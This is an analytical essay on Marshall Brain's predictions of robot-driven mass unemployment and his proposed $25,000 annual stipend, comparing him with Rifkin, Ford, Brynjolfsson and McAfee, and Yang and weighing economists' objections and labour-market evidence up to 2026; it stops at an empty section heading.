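# Marshall Brain's place in the debate on technological unemployment and basic income

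## What Brain predicted, and how it differs from Rifkin, Ford, Brynjolfsson and McAfee, and Yang

Marshall Brain (1961–2024) was an American writer and entrepreneur who founded the website HowStuffWorks in 1998 and taught at North Carolina State University. In the novella *Manna* and a series of web essays that began in 2003 with *Robotic Nation*, he argued that robots would take half of all American jobs by about the middle of the century, and that every citizen should receive $25,000 a year.

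His essays are part of a long debate about technological unemployment, the joblessness that results when machines do work that employers used to pay people to do. He proposed a kind of basic income, which is a regular cash payment to every person, with no work requirement or means test. The Basic Income Earth Network adds in *About basic income* that the money goes to individuals rather than households and comes as cash rather than food or vouchers.

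The economist John Maynard Keynes described technological unemployment as a new disease in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), arguing that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He thought the problem was temporary, and expected living standards in the richer countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, with people sharing the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American intellectuals that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, told President Lyndon Johnson that the problem was permanent. The committee argued that production would need less and less human labour because of "cybernation", its term for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. It estimated that eight million Americans wanted work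 but had none, twice the official count, and asked for an adequate income for everyone "as a matter of right". The sociologist Daniel Bell replied in 1965 that automation had reached only a couple of industries, and that real displacement would show up as productivity and unemployment rising together across the economy. James Hughes, who recounts this exchange in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* (2003), saw that evidence in the job losses and productivity gains of his own day, and placed Brain alongside the 1964 committee and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

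### Brain's four premises

Brain mixed anecdote, arithmetic and scenes from an imagined future, both in *Robotic Nation* and in its sequel, *Robots-in-2015*. The argument underneath has four premises:

1. By about 2040 a $1,000 computer will match the processing power of a human brain.
2. Machine vision will then open about half of all American jobs to robots.
3. Once one employer in an industry switches to robots, competition will make the others switch within a few years.
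4. The industry that builds and repairs the robots will itself run on robots, so displaced workers will have nowhere to go.

Brain's computing forecast extends Moore's law, the rule of thumb that processor power doubles every 18 to 24 months. Ten doublings multiply power by about 1,000 and take 15 to 20 years. Brain compared this with the record since 1981, when two decades of progress had raised clock speeds more than 300-fold and the number of transistors on a chip 1,400-fold. From this trend he projected that a $500 machine would perform 10 trillion operations a second in 2020, and that a machine in 2040 would be 1,000 times faster. He estimated that the human brain performs roughly one quadrillion operations a second. By those figures, computers would match the brain in the early 2030s and be ten times as fast by 2040. Brain was inconsistent about the date. He gave 2040 in one passage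 and "the 2050 time frame" in another, and in the sequel he wrote that computers would approach the brain in "a decade or two". In a newspaper commentary of October 2003, *Relax, Wage Slaves*, he settled on "2040 or so".

Brain argued that robots needed vision as well as processing power to do jobs such as cleaning a bathroom, because a robot that cannot pick out the objects in front of it cannot drive a car or stock a shelf. He admitted that this was partly a software problem and that nobody yet had good algorithms, but he predicted significant progress within twenty years. He supported the prediction with an analogy to aviation. Millions of people in 1900 believed that humans would never fly, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Chuck Yeager passed the speed of sound in 1947. The analogy shows how fast a field can move after a breakthrough, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough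 in vision by any particular year.

Brain arrived at the figure of half by looking at workplaces that machines had hardly touched. Restaurants, building sites and airports in 2003 ran much as they had in 1950, with people doing nearly everything, and he estimated that industries like these held at least half of American jobs. He predicted that robots with roughly human senses and dexterity would leave the laboratory by 2025 and start to replace fast-food workers, janitors and hotel housekeepers around 2030. He expected the first fully robotic fast-food restaurant to open in 2031, and more than half of the American workforce to be unemployed by 2055.

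Brain backed the forecast with a list of jobs that he expected robots to hold by 2040 or 2050:

| Industry | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Construction | 6 million |
| Manufacturing | 16 million |
| Transportation | 3 million |
| Wholesale and retail | 15 million |
| Hotels and restaurants | 10 million |
| Total | 50 million |

Brain took his total workforce from the 2000 census, which counted 114 million employees. Fifty million lost jobs would be 44 percent of that, though he wrote of half. The jobs he left out of his sum could account for the difference of seven million, since elsewhere in the essay he predicted robotic receptionists, call centres, nurses, pharmacists and teachers. He also called his total conservative. He made a bigger leap by treating lost jobs as unemployment. He compared his 50 percent with the 25 percent unemployment at the worst of the Great Depression, but a lost job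 adds to unemployment only if the person who held it finds no other work.

### Why Brain expected a fast change

In Brain's *Robots-in-2015*, competition determines how fast companies automate. He imagines an airline that removes its pilots in 2015. It can then sell cheaper tickets and schedule flights without worrying about crews, so every other airline has to follow, and within a few years the 66,000 members of the pilots' union are out of work. At about the same time, a large retailer brings in robots that navigate the shelves using bar codes and radio tags. Its rivals copy it within about five years or go out of business, and ten million shop workers lose their jobs.

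For a single employer the decision turns on how soon a robot pays for itself. Brain priced a humanoid robot at $10,000 in 2030 and had it replace three employees who each work six hours a day. The owner, he wrote, would recover the cost in four months. He did not show the calculation, but the federal minimum wage of $5.15 an hour, which he mentions in the sequel, makes it easy to reconstruct:

$10,000 ÷ (3 workers × 6 hours × $5.15) ≈ 108 days

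That is about three and a half months if the restaurant opens every day, with a little left over for electricity and repairs. The owner's wait depends heavily on the price of the robot, and at $50,000 it would be about eighteen months.

The Ad Hoc Committee had reported in 1964 that a durable machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced, which is also a payback of four months. But employers then could use such machines only for particular kinds of work. Brain's robot was supposed to mop floors, wipe tables and mow grass, so the same calculation would apply to restaurants, shops and hotels at once.

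The remaining premise matters most because it implies that a wave of job losses would become lasting unemployment. Brain granted that earlier machines had created jobs as well as eliminating them. A backhoe replaced a hundred men with shovels, but many former ditch diggers found work in the new backhoe factories. He then ruled out the jobs that a robot industry might offer. Robots would assemble other robots, customers would order them over the web, and driverless trucks would take broken ones to automated repair shops. Programming and engineering would go to countries such as India, Russia and China, where engineers cost a tenth as much.

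The point about engineers does not fit with the rest. A person still does a job that moves to India, so an American who loses it has lost it to offshoring, not technological unemployment. Brain also relied on offshoring for assembly work, in case robot factories needed some people. Strictly, he argued that the robot industry would create few jobs in the United States.

Brain also asked why the economy, if it could invent tens of millions of better jobs for people who flipped burgers and stocked shelves, had not already done so. The United States was then in a jobless recovery, a period after a recession in which output grows but employment does not. It had lost 2.7 million jobs since the recession of 2001 began, which Brain called "exactly what you would expect in a robotic nation". He also dismissed the prospect of shorter hours, reasoning that employers have no cause to raise pay or cut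 the working week when tens of millions of people are looking for work. If he was right, the fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted would not arrive by itself.

### The same fear with other machines

Much of this was already in *The End of Work* (1995) by Jeremy Rifkin, president of the Foundation on Economic Trends, a small think tank. Rifkin foresaw a "near-workerless world" and wrote that 90 million of 124 million American jobs were "potentially vulnerable to replacement by machines". Bob Black quotes both phrases in *What is Wrong with this Picture?*, his review of the book. Rifkin's figure is 73 percent of jobs, far above Brain's 44 percent, but his claim is weaker because he was counting jobs that machines might take at some time and gave no date.

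Rifkin expected the computers, robots and telecommunications equipment of 1995 to nearly eliminate occupations such as secretary, bank teller, telephone operator, librarian and middle manager. His prediction did not depend on humanoid robots. In its summary of *The End of Work*, the Foundation on Economic Trends describes a world splitting into an information elite and a growing mass of permanently displaced workers.

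Rifkin and Brain hold similar views on where those workers could go. In a magazine essay of the same year, *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, Rifkin discussed an objection the economist Laura Tyson had put to him, that the car destroyed jobs in the buggy trade but created more on the assembly line. He called her argument compelling but still doubted it. He thought new products would come from factories with hardly any workers, and that the knowledge professions would never have room for the millions whom automation displaced. Like Brain, he started from a jobless recovery, in his case that of 1993 to 1995. Forecasts of this kind tend to appear when work is scarce, as Keynes's did in 1930, Brain's in 2003 and Martin Ford's in 2009.

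Ford, who ran a software company in Silicon Valley, disagreed with Brain about how capable a machine must be to replace a worker. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Ford (2009) argued that machines don't have to become like people to replace them, because most jobs use only a small part of what a person can do. A radiologist trains for thirteen years or more after high school, but spends the day interpreting images whose scale and orientation are known in advance, which suits software well. A housekeeper needs no formal education, but has to recognise hundreds or thousands of objects in any position and put each one back where it belongs. Ford therefore thought the radiologist was in more danger, whereas Brain had put hotel housekeepers in the first wave.

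Part of Brain's forecast doesn't depend on humanoid robots. He expected kiosks and self-service checkouts to eliminate five million retail jobs in the fifteen years from 2001, and improved autopilots to replace pilots. But the rest of the fifty million job losses he predicted depend on robots that see, move and handle things about as well as people do. In *Relax, Wage Slaves*, he called these robots a second intelligent species.

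Ford's argument did not depend on a machine that could do a whole job, either. He argued that if software takes over a fifth of a radiologist's work, one radiologist in five becomes unnecessary. This assumes that the number of scans stays the same. He was more cautious than Brain about predicting the automation of physical work. He thought car mechanics were safe for the time being, and so were truck drivers, because few people would want to share the road with 50-ton driverless trucks and the drivers had a powerful union. The two men agreed about shops. Ford described a shelf-stocking robot much like Brain's and expected that once one chain used it, every other chain would follow. He knew Brain's earlier work, and referred readers to the "Robotic Nation" blog in a footnote in his book.

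Brain and Ford both noticed how little work had changed, but they interpreted it differently. Brain concluded that automation had barely begun. Ford listed the 28 occupations that each employed at least a million Americans in 2006, together 38 percent of all workers, and found only one, fast-food work, that could not have existed in 1930. He took this as evidence that new technology does not create new kinds of jobs in large numbers, and so would not provide enough work for cashiers and clerks who lost their jobs.

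He was vaguer than Brain about how many jobs machines would take and when. He asked readers to suppose that machines take 40 or 50 percent of the jobs of "average" people and added that the exact number did not matter. He thought machines with enough specialised intelligence for routine jobs might arrive within a decade or two. An Associated Press report, *Imagining a future when machines have all the jobs* (2013), describes the book's nightmare scenario as 75 percent unemployment among American workers by 2089.

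In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) replaced the word "routine" with "predictable". He argued that a job is at risk if another person could learn it by studying a detailed record of everything its holder has done, because a learning algorithm could use the same record. Ford also explained more plainly why he thought the past was no guide. Machines had been tools that made workers more productive, but now they were turning into workers. Earlier automation affected one sector at a time and left others for people to move into, whereas information technology reaches every industry. New companies such as Google and Facebook use labour-saving technology from their first day and employ few people for their size. Brain had made the same point about robot makers, and Ford extended it to nearly all new industries.

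### Jobs or wages

In the same book, Ford noted that a typical American production worker earned about 13 percent less in 2013 than in 1973, after inflation, while productivity rose 107 percent. He saw this as a symptom of a labour market heading towards joblessness. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treated pay and inequality as the main issue.

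In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Brynjolfsson and McAfee agreed with the end-of-work writers that computers were changing employment deeply, but they did not expect human workers as a whole to become obsolete. They argued that digital technology was improving faster than skills and organisations could adapt. *The Second Machine Age* (2014) pairs "bounty", the growing abundance of goods and services, with "spread", the widening differences in who gets them. People with scarce skills, a few superstars and the owners of capital gain, while people with ordinary skills may keep their jobs and still fall behind. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also thought technological unemployment proper was possible, because if the market value of someone's work drops below what a person can live on, no acceptable wage will keep that person employed. They treat this as the end point of a decline in wages, while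 Brain describes workers going straight from a paycheck to nothing.

Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, argued in *The War on Normal People* (2018) that automation had already destroyed about four million American factory jobs since 2000. He said it was moving on to the five largest groups of occupations: office and administrative support, sales, food service, transport and factory production. These employed about 68 million of 140 million workers, or 49 percent. Brain's list was nearly the same, but had builders instead of office clerks. Yang had different machines in mind: self-driving trucks, ordering kiosks and call-centre software, much of it on trial or in use as he wrote. American unemployment was only about 4 percent in early 2018, so he could not point to a jobless recovery as Rifkin and Brain had done. He relied more on people who had stopped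 looking for work and were therefore not counted as unemployed.

| Writer | Cause | Workers hit | Date given | Why this time differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkin | Computers, robots and telecommunications | Up to 90 of 124 million, in factories and offices | Under way in 1995; no end date | New industries need few workers, and knowledge work has too few places |
| Brain | Robots with near-human senses | 50 of 114 million, mostly in manual and service work | Half of workers unemployed by 2055 | Robots build and repair the robots |
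| Ford | Software and robots for routine or predictable work | "Average" workers and many graduates | From a decade or two after 2009 | Machines turn from tools into workers, in every industry |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | Fast-improving digital technology | People with ordinary skills, mainly through their pay | Under way by 2011 | Technology outruns skills and organisations |
| Yang | Software, kiosks and self-driving vehicles | Five groups of occupations, 68 of 140 million | Under way since about 2000 | Automation spreads from factories to the most common jobs |

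The writers disagree about the technology and the harm it does, so the same evidence can support one writer's forecast and weaken another's. If software read scans and drafted contracts while people still cleaned hotel rooms, that would support Ford, but most of Brain's forecast would not yet have come true. If robots took over restaurant kitchens and the cooks found other work, Brain would be right about the technology and wrong about unemployment. Only Brynjolfsson and McAfee could claim to have predicted falling pay with nearly everyone in work.

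## Economists' objections and what the evidence shows

Most economists accept that machines eliminate jobs but doubt that they cause lasting unemployment. They think forecasts like Brain's rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every job lost to a machine is lost permanently.

### Cheaper goods and new work

In 2016 John Lewis, a researcher at the Bank of England, defended this objection on the bank's staff blog. He had earlier used a parable by the economist Paul Krugman about an economy that makes only hot dogs and buns. In this version there are 30 workers, a sausage takes the labour of two people and a bun the labour of one, and customers want one bun with each sausage. Twenty people therefore make ten sausages, and the other ten make ten buns. If a machine halves the labour in a sausage and output stays the same,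 ten sausage makers are no longer needed. But if five of them move to buns and the other five keep making sausages, all 30 workers still have jobs and they make 15 of each, which is 50% more food.

In a real economy, the adjustment works through spending. Brookings' *A Cheerful Welcome to the Robots, Our Future Work Overlords* argues that cheaper goods leave people with spare money, which they use to pay others to do things for them. This also answers Brain's question about why the better jobs did not already exist in 2003. The workers who would fill them were still in their old jobs, and customers were spending their money on the old goods at the old prices.

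Brain's robots would enter many industries at once, so displaced workers might have no bun factory to move to. Lewis replied with a second parable, in which everyone fishes for a living. Firms that get better nets could catch the same amount of fish with fewer people, but it is more profitable to keep everyone and catch more. The blogger Richard Serlin objected in the comments that people will only eat so much fish. If the price collapses and the fishermen have no other skills, their wages could drop below what they need to live on.

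Brain, in *Robotic Nation FAQ*, gave four reasons why robots would differ from earlier machines:

- They would threaten half of the labour force, which no single technology had done before.
- The robot industry would employ very few people.
- Robots would be a "second intelligent species" that competes with humans for jobs.
- Productivity gains no longer led to higher wages and shorter hours, because most of the money went to the wealthy.

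The scale of the job losses Brain predicted does not by itself answer the objection. Lewis pointed out that half of the American workforce was in agriculture at the end of the nineteenth century. Most of those jobs disappeared and the economy produced others, but this took several generations. Brain expected robots to take half of all jobs in "just a decade or two", which Lewis thought unlikely because the Industrial Revolution had taken at least 50 years. In the FAQ, Brain allowed that the economy might invent new jobs for the 50 million unemployed, but not instantly, and he compared the years in between to the Great Depression. This is a milder claim than the one in *Robotic Nation*, that robots would quickly fill any new jobs as well.

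Economists expect displaced cooks to find work wherever customers spend the money they save, which could be in nursing homes or music schools. The point about the robot industry doesn't answer this objection, because it only rebuts the claim that the cooks will build robots.

The comparison with a second intelligent species does answer the objection. If robots can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, extra spending creates work, but not for people. Lewis accepted that this was plausible in theory and did not commit the fallacy. He took the idea from the economists Noah Smith and Brad DeLong. DeLong had argued that machines replaced human muscle long ago but people remained the only source of intelligence. If that changed, he argued, human labour could become obsolete, as horses' labour had. Lewis doubted that this would happen in his lifetime.

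The argument then depends on how much the robots can do. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Giant fire-breathing robots with rocket boots and laser eyes* suggests that a robot might drive a car but would not fluff a pillow, and that people would fill the jobs robots could not handle. Brain left room for such jobs, since the robots he expected in 2025 "could not 'think' creatively like human beings", though he thought this would not matter. His best answer to the economists therefore requires more capable robots than the ones he forecast.

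Brain's point about wages concerns who gets the gains from automation, which is a separate question from whether automation causes unemployment. An economy can share its gains very unequally while everyone has a job. The facts about wages are also in dispute. Brookings' *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment* puts the rise in median household income between 1964 and 2007 at about 75 percent, although men's earnings grew mostly in the 1960s.

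### Moving to the jobs that remain

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reviewed Ford's *Rise of the Robots* in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015). He had already argued with Ford over consumer demand in 2009. In the review, he asked why people who lost their jobs to robots would not switch to jobs that robots could not yet do, as workers had done for centuries. Ford had written that new industries employ few people, but Hanson replied that this did not explain why old industries could not hire more.

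If automation eliminated 50 million jobs, as Brain predicted, the other 64 million would have to grow in number by 78 percent to absorb the displaced workers. Over the 25 years he allowed in *Robotic Nation*, that is about 2.3 percent a year, close to the growth of American payrolls in the 1970s. Over a single decade, it would be about 6 percent a year, far faster than in any decade since the Second World War. Hanson's objection, though strong against slow automation, is therefore much weaker if automation happens quickly.

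Hanson did argue against rapid displacement. Computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years, while the rate at which machines displaced workers had stayed fairly steady. He inferred that jobs differ greatly in the computing power they require, and that there was no reason to expect machines to take over a large group of them at once. Brain expected this to happen because he thought a lack of machine vision was keeping robots out of half of all jobs. He compared it to chess, where computers lost to good players for decades and then, once they had enough processing power, beat nearly everyone. The chess example shows that a threshold can exist for one task, but not whether cleaning, bricklaying and nursing share one.

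In his review, Hanson is harshest about Ford's use of impressive demonstrations, such as Google's self-driving cars and IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion, Watson. A similar wave of excitement in the 1980s had led Hanson to leave graduate school in physics for nine years of AI research. He had since bet $1,200, at odds of 12 to 1, that labour's share of American income would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. He was right, as the share was still above 50 percent that year on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure. But the threshold was so low that labour's share could have fallen considerably and Hanson would still have won.

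He underestimated how fast AI would advance. AI researchers had told him informally that their fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, so he estimated that many fields would need another two to four centuries to reach it. Within ten years, language models were writing software and answering graduate-level science questions. This mistake strengthens his point about timing, because even much faster progress than he expected had not produced mass unemployment by 2025.

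### Whole jobs and single tasks

Ford also relied on a figure very close to Brain's. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine features of each occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, then used it to score 702 occupations. Hanson complained that the labels were subjective and that Frey and Osborne gave almost no justification for them.

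Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn found a different weakness: Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single score, as if everyone in it did the same tasks. A machine may take over some of a job's tasks and leave the others. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and put only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. Retail work explains much of the difference. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92 percent chance of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 4 percent of them did their jobs without any teamwork or face-to-face contact, both of which machines of the time handled badly.

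Of Brain's 114 million employees, 47 percent is 54 million and 9 percent is about 10 million. His method was cruder than Frey and Osborne's because he counted whole industries. The six million construction jobs on his list include bookkeepers and site managers, and the 16 million in manufacturing include engineers and sales staff. Brain could reply that a robot with human senses would do every task in a job, so the mix of tasks would not matter. That may be true once such robots exist, but the mix would still matter during the decades when robots can do only part of the work.

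David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, explained in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) why partial automation can help workers. When a machine takes over some tasks, the tasks that people still do often become more valuable. His best-known example is the cash machine, which Brain had listed among the first signs of the robotic takeover. American banks quadrupled their cash machines to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Branches cost less to run because each needed fewer tellers, and banks opened more of them. Tellers there spent more time on selling and advice. The same reasoning weakens Ford's arithmetic about radiologists, since cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

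The effect may not last. When Lewis used the same example, readers pointed out that banks were already closing branches because customers had moved online.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured the effect of industrial robots on employment and wages. They compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which had many more industries adopting robots than others. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers in that period, which eliminated about 400,000 jobs. This is evidence against the most optimistic version of the lump-of-labour objection, that new work fully replaces the old. But 400,000 is only 2.5 percent of the manufacturing jobs that Brain expected robots to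 take. All four studies are also about machines that came before language models, so they provide little evidence about how many tasks AI can do today.

### Brain's forecasts against the calendar

Brain's main evidence in 2003 was the jobless recovery, which he called "a direct result of automation and robots". It ended soon afterwards. American employment passed its 2001 peak in early 2005, and by 2007 unemployment was no higher than 5 percent, even counting people who had given up looking. Many factory jobs never came back, but one of the articles Brain quoted as evidence blamed their loss on low-wage countries such as China.

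Brain wrote in the FAQ that the country might grow its way out of the slump this time, but he thought that ten years later "there will be growing unemployment that we cannot stop". Unemployment fell every year from 2011 to 2019, reaching about 3.5 percent by the end of 2019. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his own schedule, in which robots start replacing people in large numbers only around 2030.

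His predictions for particular jobs did no better. Airlines did not remove their pilots in 2015, and American rules still require two in the cockpit. By then Brain had changed his mind, and Chapter 3 of *The Second Intelligent Species* (Brain 2015) names truck drivers as the likely first group to lose their jobs. Kiosks and self-service checkouts spread as he expected, but American shops employed slightly more people in 2016 than in 2001, although he had predicted a loss of five million jobs. He also expected robots to start stocking shelves in 2015 and displace ten million workers in about five years, or some 167,000 a month, but in November 2026 retail employment fell by 6,000.

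Brain did much better on computing power. He had forecast a $500 games machine for 2020, and in November of that year Microsoft and Sony each released a console at almost exactly that price:

| | Brain's forecast for 2020 | PlayStation 5 | Xbox Series X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | $499.99 | $499.99 |
| Operations per second | 10 trillion | 10.3 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Memory | 1 terabyte | 16 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
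| Storage | 1,000–2,000 terabytes | 0.825 terabytes | 1 terabyte |

The Sony figures come from Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation 5 Launches this November at $399 for PS5 Digital Edition* (2020). Schreier's *It's official* (2020) gives the Xbox's price, and Xbox gives its specifications. Both consoles reach these speeds with graphics chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel, so the match slightly overstates the accuracy of Brain, who was writing about ordinary processors. He overestimated memory about 60-fold and storage at least 1,000-fold. In 2015 he redid the extrapolation with smaller numbers, 128 gigabytes of memory and 250 terabytes of storage, but these were still far too high.

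Brain treated hardware as the main thing holding robots back. He was right about processors, but robot shop assistants did not appear when he predicted, even though the consoles had arrived on time. He expected the main wave of replacement to start in 2030, so it is too early to say he was wrong about that.

### Jobs and AI in 2026

American unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026), but it fell that month because people left the labour force. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

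As Yang argued in 2018, the shrinking labour force could hide some victims of automation, but low immigration is a simpler explanation for much of the weak hiring. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that net immigration was close to zero, so even 47,000 new jobs a month, the average for the autumn, would keep unemployment from rising. Pay was a worse sign, because hourly wages grew by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent. Workers' buying power therefore fell while nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had described this combination, but inflation can produce it without automation.

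The clearest sign of an AI effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. In occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, language models can do or assist with many of the tasks. The researchers found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since generative AI spread. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the result held after Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks to individual firms, and that employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

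The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap had widened to 19 percent by June 2026. It still found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap is relative to less exposed workers of the same age, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people are unemployed. Some may have found work in other occupations.

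One possible reason for the age difference is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up on the job and rarely write down. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) attributes this suggestion to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It also cites a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023. The tacit knowledge explanation would fit Ford's 2015 rule that a job is at risk if it can be learned from a detailed record of past work.

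Whether AI caused the gap is still uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also argues. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) describes a divided literature. Lambert and Schindler found that the apparent effect of AI weakens considerably in some settings once they account for remote work, and Fairlie and Wu found no distinct drop in junior hiring after language models arrived. By contrast, Ando and colleagues found that online job advertisements in 110 economies declined for more exposed occupations relative to others.

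The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that detected no link between AI and total employment. It also reports that after ChatGPT came out, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. If the effect on young workers is real, it supports Ford more than Brain, who expected robots to replace fast-food workers and cleaners first.

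## Who would buy the goods, and who should be paid

Brain and Ford disagreed about whose jobs would go first, but both warned that if machines put most workers out of work, companies would run short of people to sell to, because workers are also customers.

### Workers as customers

In *Robotic Freedom*, Brain traced the money that passes through a typical company. All of it comes originally from people who buy things, and all of it ends up with people as wages, benefits or dividends. In his FAQ, Brain called the economy "one big cycle" that stops when consumers have nothing to spend. Rifkin had raised the same worry in his 1995 essay for Mother Jones, and he also worried about investment. Pension funds owned more than a third of American corporate shares, so companies that got rid of workers with pensions also cut off a source of their own capital.

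Ford based his version on mass production. Goods are cheap because factories make them in huge numbers, and that requires huge numbers of customers, since even a very rich person will not buy 40 mobile phones. In 2009 Ford argued about this with Hanson, whose 1998 paper described an economy in which machines can replace workers completely. In Hanson's models, growth may speed up tenfold or more while wages fall below what people need to live on. Ford thought this was impossible, because most consumer spending comes out of wages.

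Hanson replied on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Take both econ tech seriously*, arguing that companies could switch to making what the rich want, and that the income workers lose goes to the owners of capital. Suppose wages make up $60 of every $100 of income, and machines cut them to $30 while output stays the same. The owners then receive $70 instead of $40. Total sales hold up if they spend the extra $30 on yachts or invest it in new factories, but fall if they leave it idle.

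In *Response to Robin Hanson*, Ford expected the wealthy to leave their money idle. Businesses invest because they expect to sell more later, and they would have no reason to expect that while their customers were losing their jobs. He recalled a television report from the financial crisis about very wealthy people who bought gold and had it shipped to their estates. He also imagined a fast transition in which unemployment passes 15 percent and climbs to 20 percent, house prices collapse, and homeowners, expecting to lose their jobs too, stop paying their mortgages to hoard cash. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall. Ford replied with a graph showing that production had fallen in the recession then under way.

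Ford has the better case about the transition. Hanson's accounting shows who receives the income from whatever the economy produces, but not how much it will produce, and the recession showed that a collapse in credit and spending can lower output. But that recession ended without a permanent income for everyone. In the long run Hanson's argument is stronger, because industries can adapt to fewer, richer customers. Ford later accepted that they might. In his review of *Rise of the Robots*, Hanson quotes him on an economy that serves only "a super-wealthy elite", which Ford called the most frightening scenario of all. By then Ford's objection was that only the rich would get the goods. The demand argument can therefore justify emergency payments during a crash, but a permanent income needs a different justification.

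### Brain's $25,000 a year

Brain wanted to pay every US citizen a stipend of $25,000 a year, whether or not they had a job. J. K. Rowling was living on public assistance when she wrote her first Harry Potter book, and Brain believed that many other people never write or invent anything because they spend their days scrubbing toilets for the minimum wage. He thought the stipend would also end what he called economic coercion, the power of employers to push down pay when the alternative to a job is destitution.

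The money would go into a central account and be paid out in equal monthly payments. Brain took the idea from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which shares out money from the state's oil and paid every resident about $1,500 in 2002. He listed sixteen possible sources, though he did not endorse all of them. Advertisements on the backs of banknotes might bring in $25 a person each year. Advertising on all public property might raise $100 billion, or about $350 a person, and a one-cent charge on each of 10 trillion emails would raise the same. But Bill Gates proposed the email charge to deter spam, and it would raise less if it succeeded because people would send fewer emails.

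Brain also suggested a national mutual fund that would own a share of every American company, for example 20 percent, and pay dividends to all citizens. By his figures, Microsoft and Wal-Mart together earned about $18 billion in 2003. A fifth of that, paid out in full, comes to $12 for each American. Most of the stipend would therefore have to come from the taxes on his list, which included a value-added tax, a national property tax and heavy taxes on incomes above $500,000 or $1 million.

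The total is very large:

$25,000 × 300 million people = $7.5 trillion a year

Brain put American GDP at $10 trillion, so the stipend would take three-quarters of it. The actual figure for 2003 was about $11.5 trillion, which lowers the share to two-thirds.

The gross cost of a basic income overstates the burden, because many people would both pay tax and receive the income. Howard estimates in *UBI*, a defence of basic income, that the net cost of $1,000 a month could be as little as a sixth of the gross cost. This distinction helps Brain much less, because his payment is so large relative to average income. On his figures, a flat tax would have to take 75 percent of all income to pay for the stipend alone. He would have saved some money by abolishing Social Security and welfare, but the whole federal budget was only a little over $2 trillion.

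In the FAQ, Brain replied that the stipend would start small. The central account would pay everyone $500 in 2004, at a cost of $150 billion, and $1,000 in 2005. People would spend the money, the economy would grow, and GDP would "soon" be $20 trillion. But if the payment rose by $500 every year, it would not reach the full $25,000 until 2053, and Brain wanted it to get there within one or two decades.

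He also relied on a multiplier, the effect by which one person's spending becomes another's income and is partly spent again. This can raise output in a slump, when workers and factories are idle, but it cannot keep doubling an economy that is already busy. If the money comes from taxes, the taxpayers also have less to spend. Brain's better argument was that robots would make the country much richer. If output per person quadrupled, the stipend would cost about a fifth of GDP, but the full amount could not be paid until robots had produced that growth.

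Brain argued that the stipend would not cause inflation because the government already collected and spent $2 trillion a year, and paid Social Security to tens of millions of people, without causing any. This is reasonable for a stipend funded by taxes, because the taxes and payments move spending from one group to another. The argument is harder to reconcile with his claim that the stipend would greatly increase total spending. If shops and builders could not supply more goods and homes, some of the extra spending would raise prices and rents.

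In *The Second Intelligent Species*, Brain later added a stranger source of money. When a machine replaced a truck driver or a waiter, the company would keep the job on its books as a "virtual" job and pay its wages into the central account. This would link the payments directly to automation, but it would also remove much of the reason to automate. The restaurant robot in *Robotic Nation* pays for itself only because three workers leave the payroll. If the restaurant still had to pay their wages into the account, the robot would save nothing on labour.

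### The Australia Project

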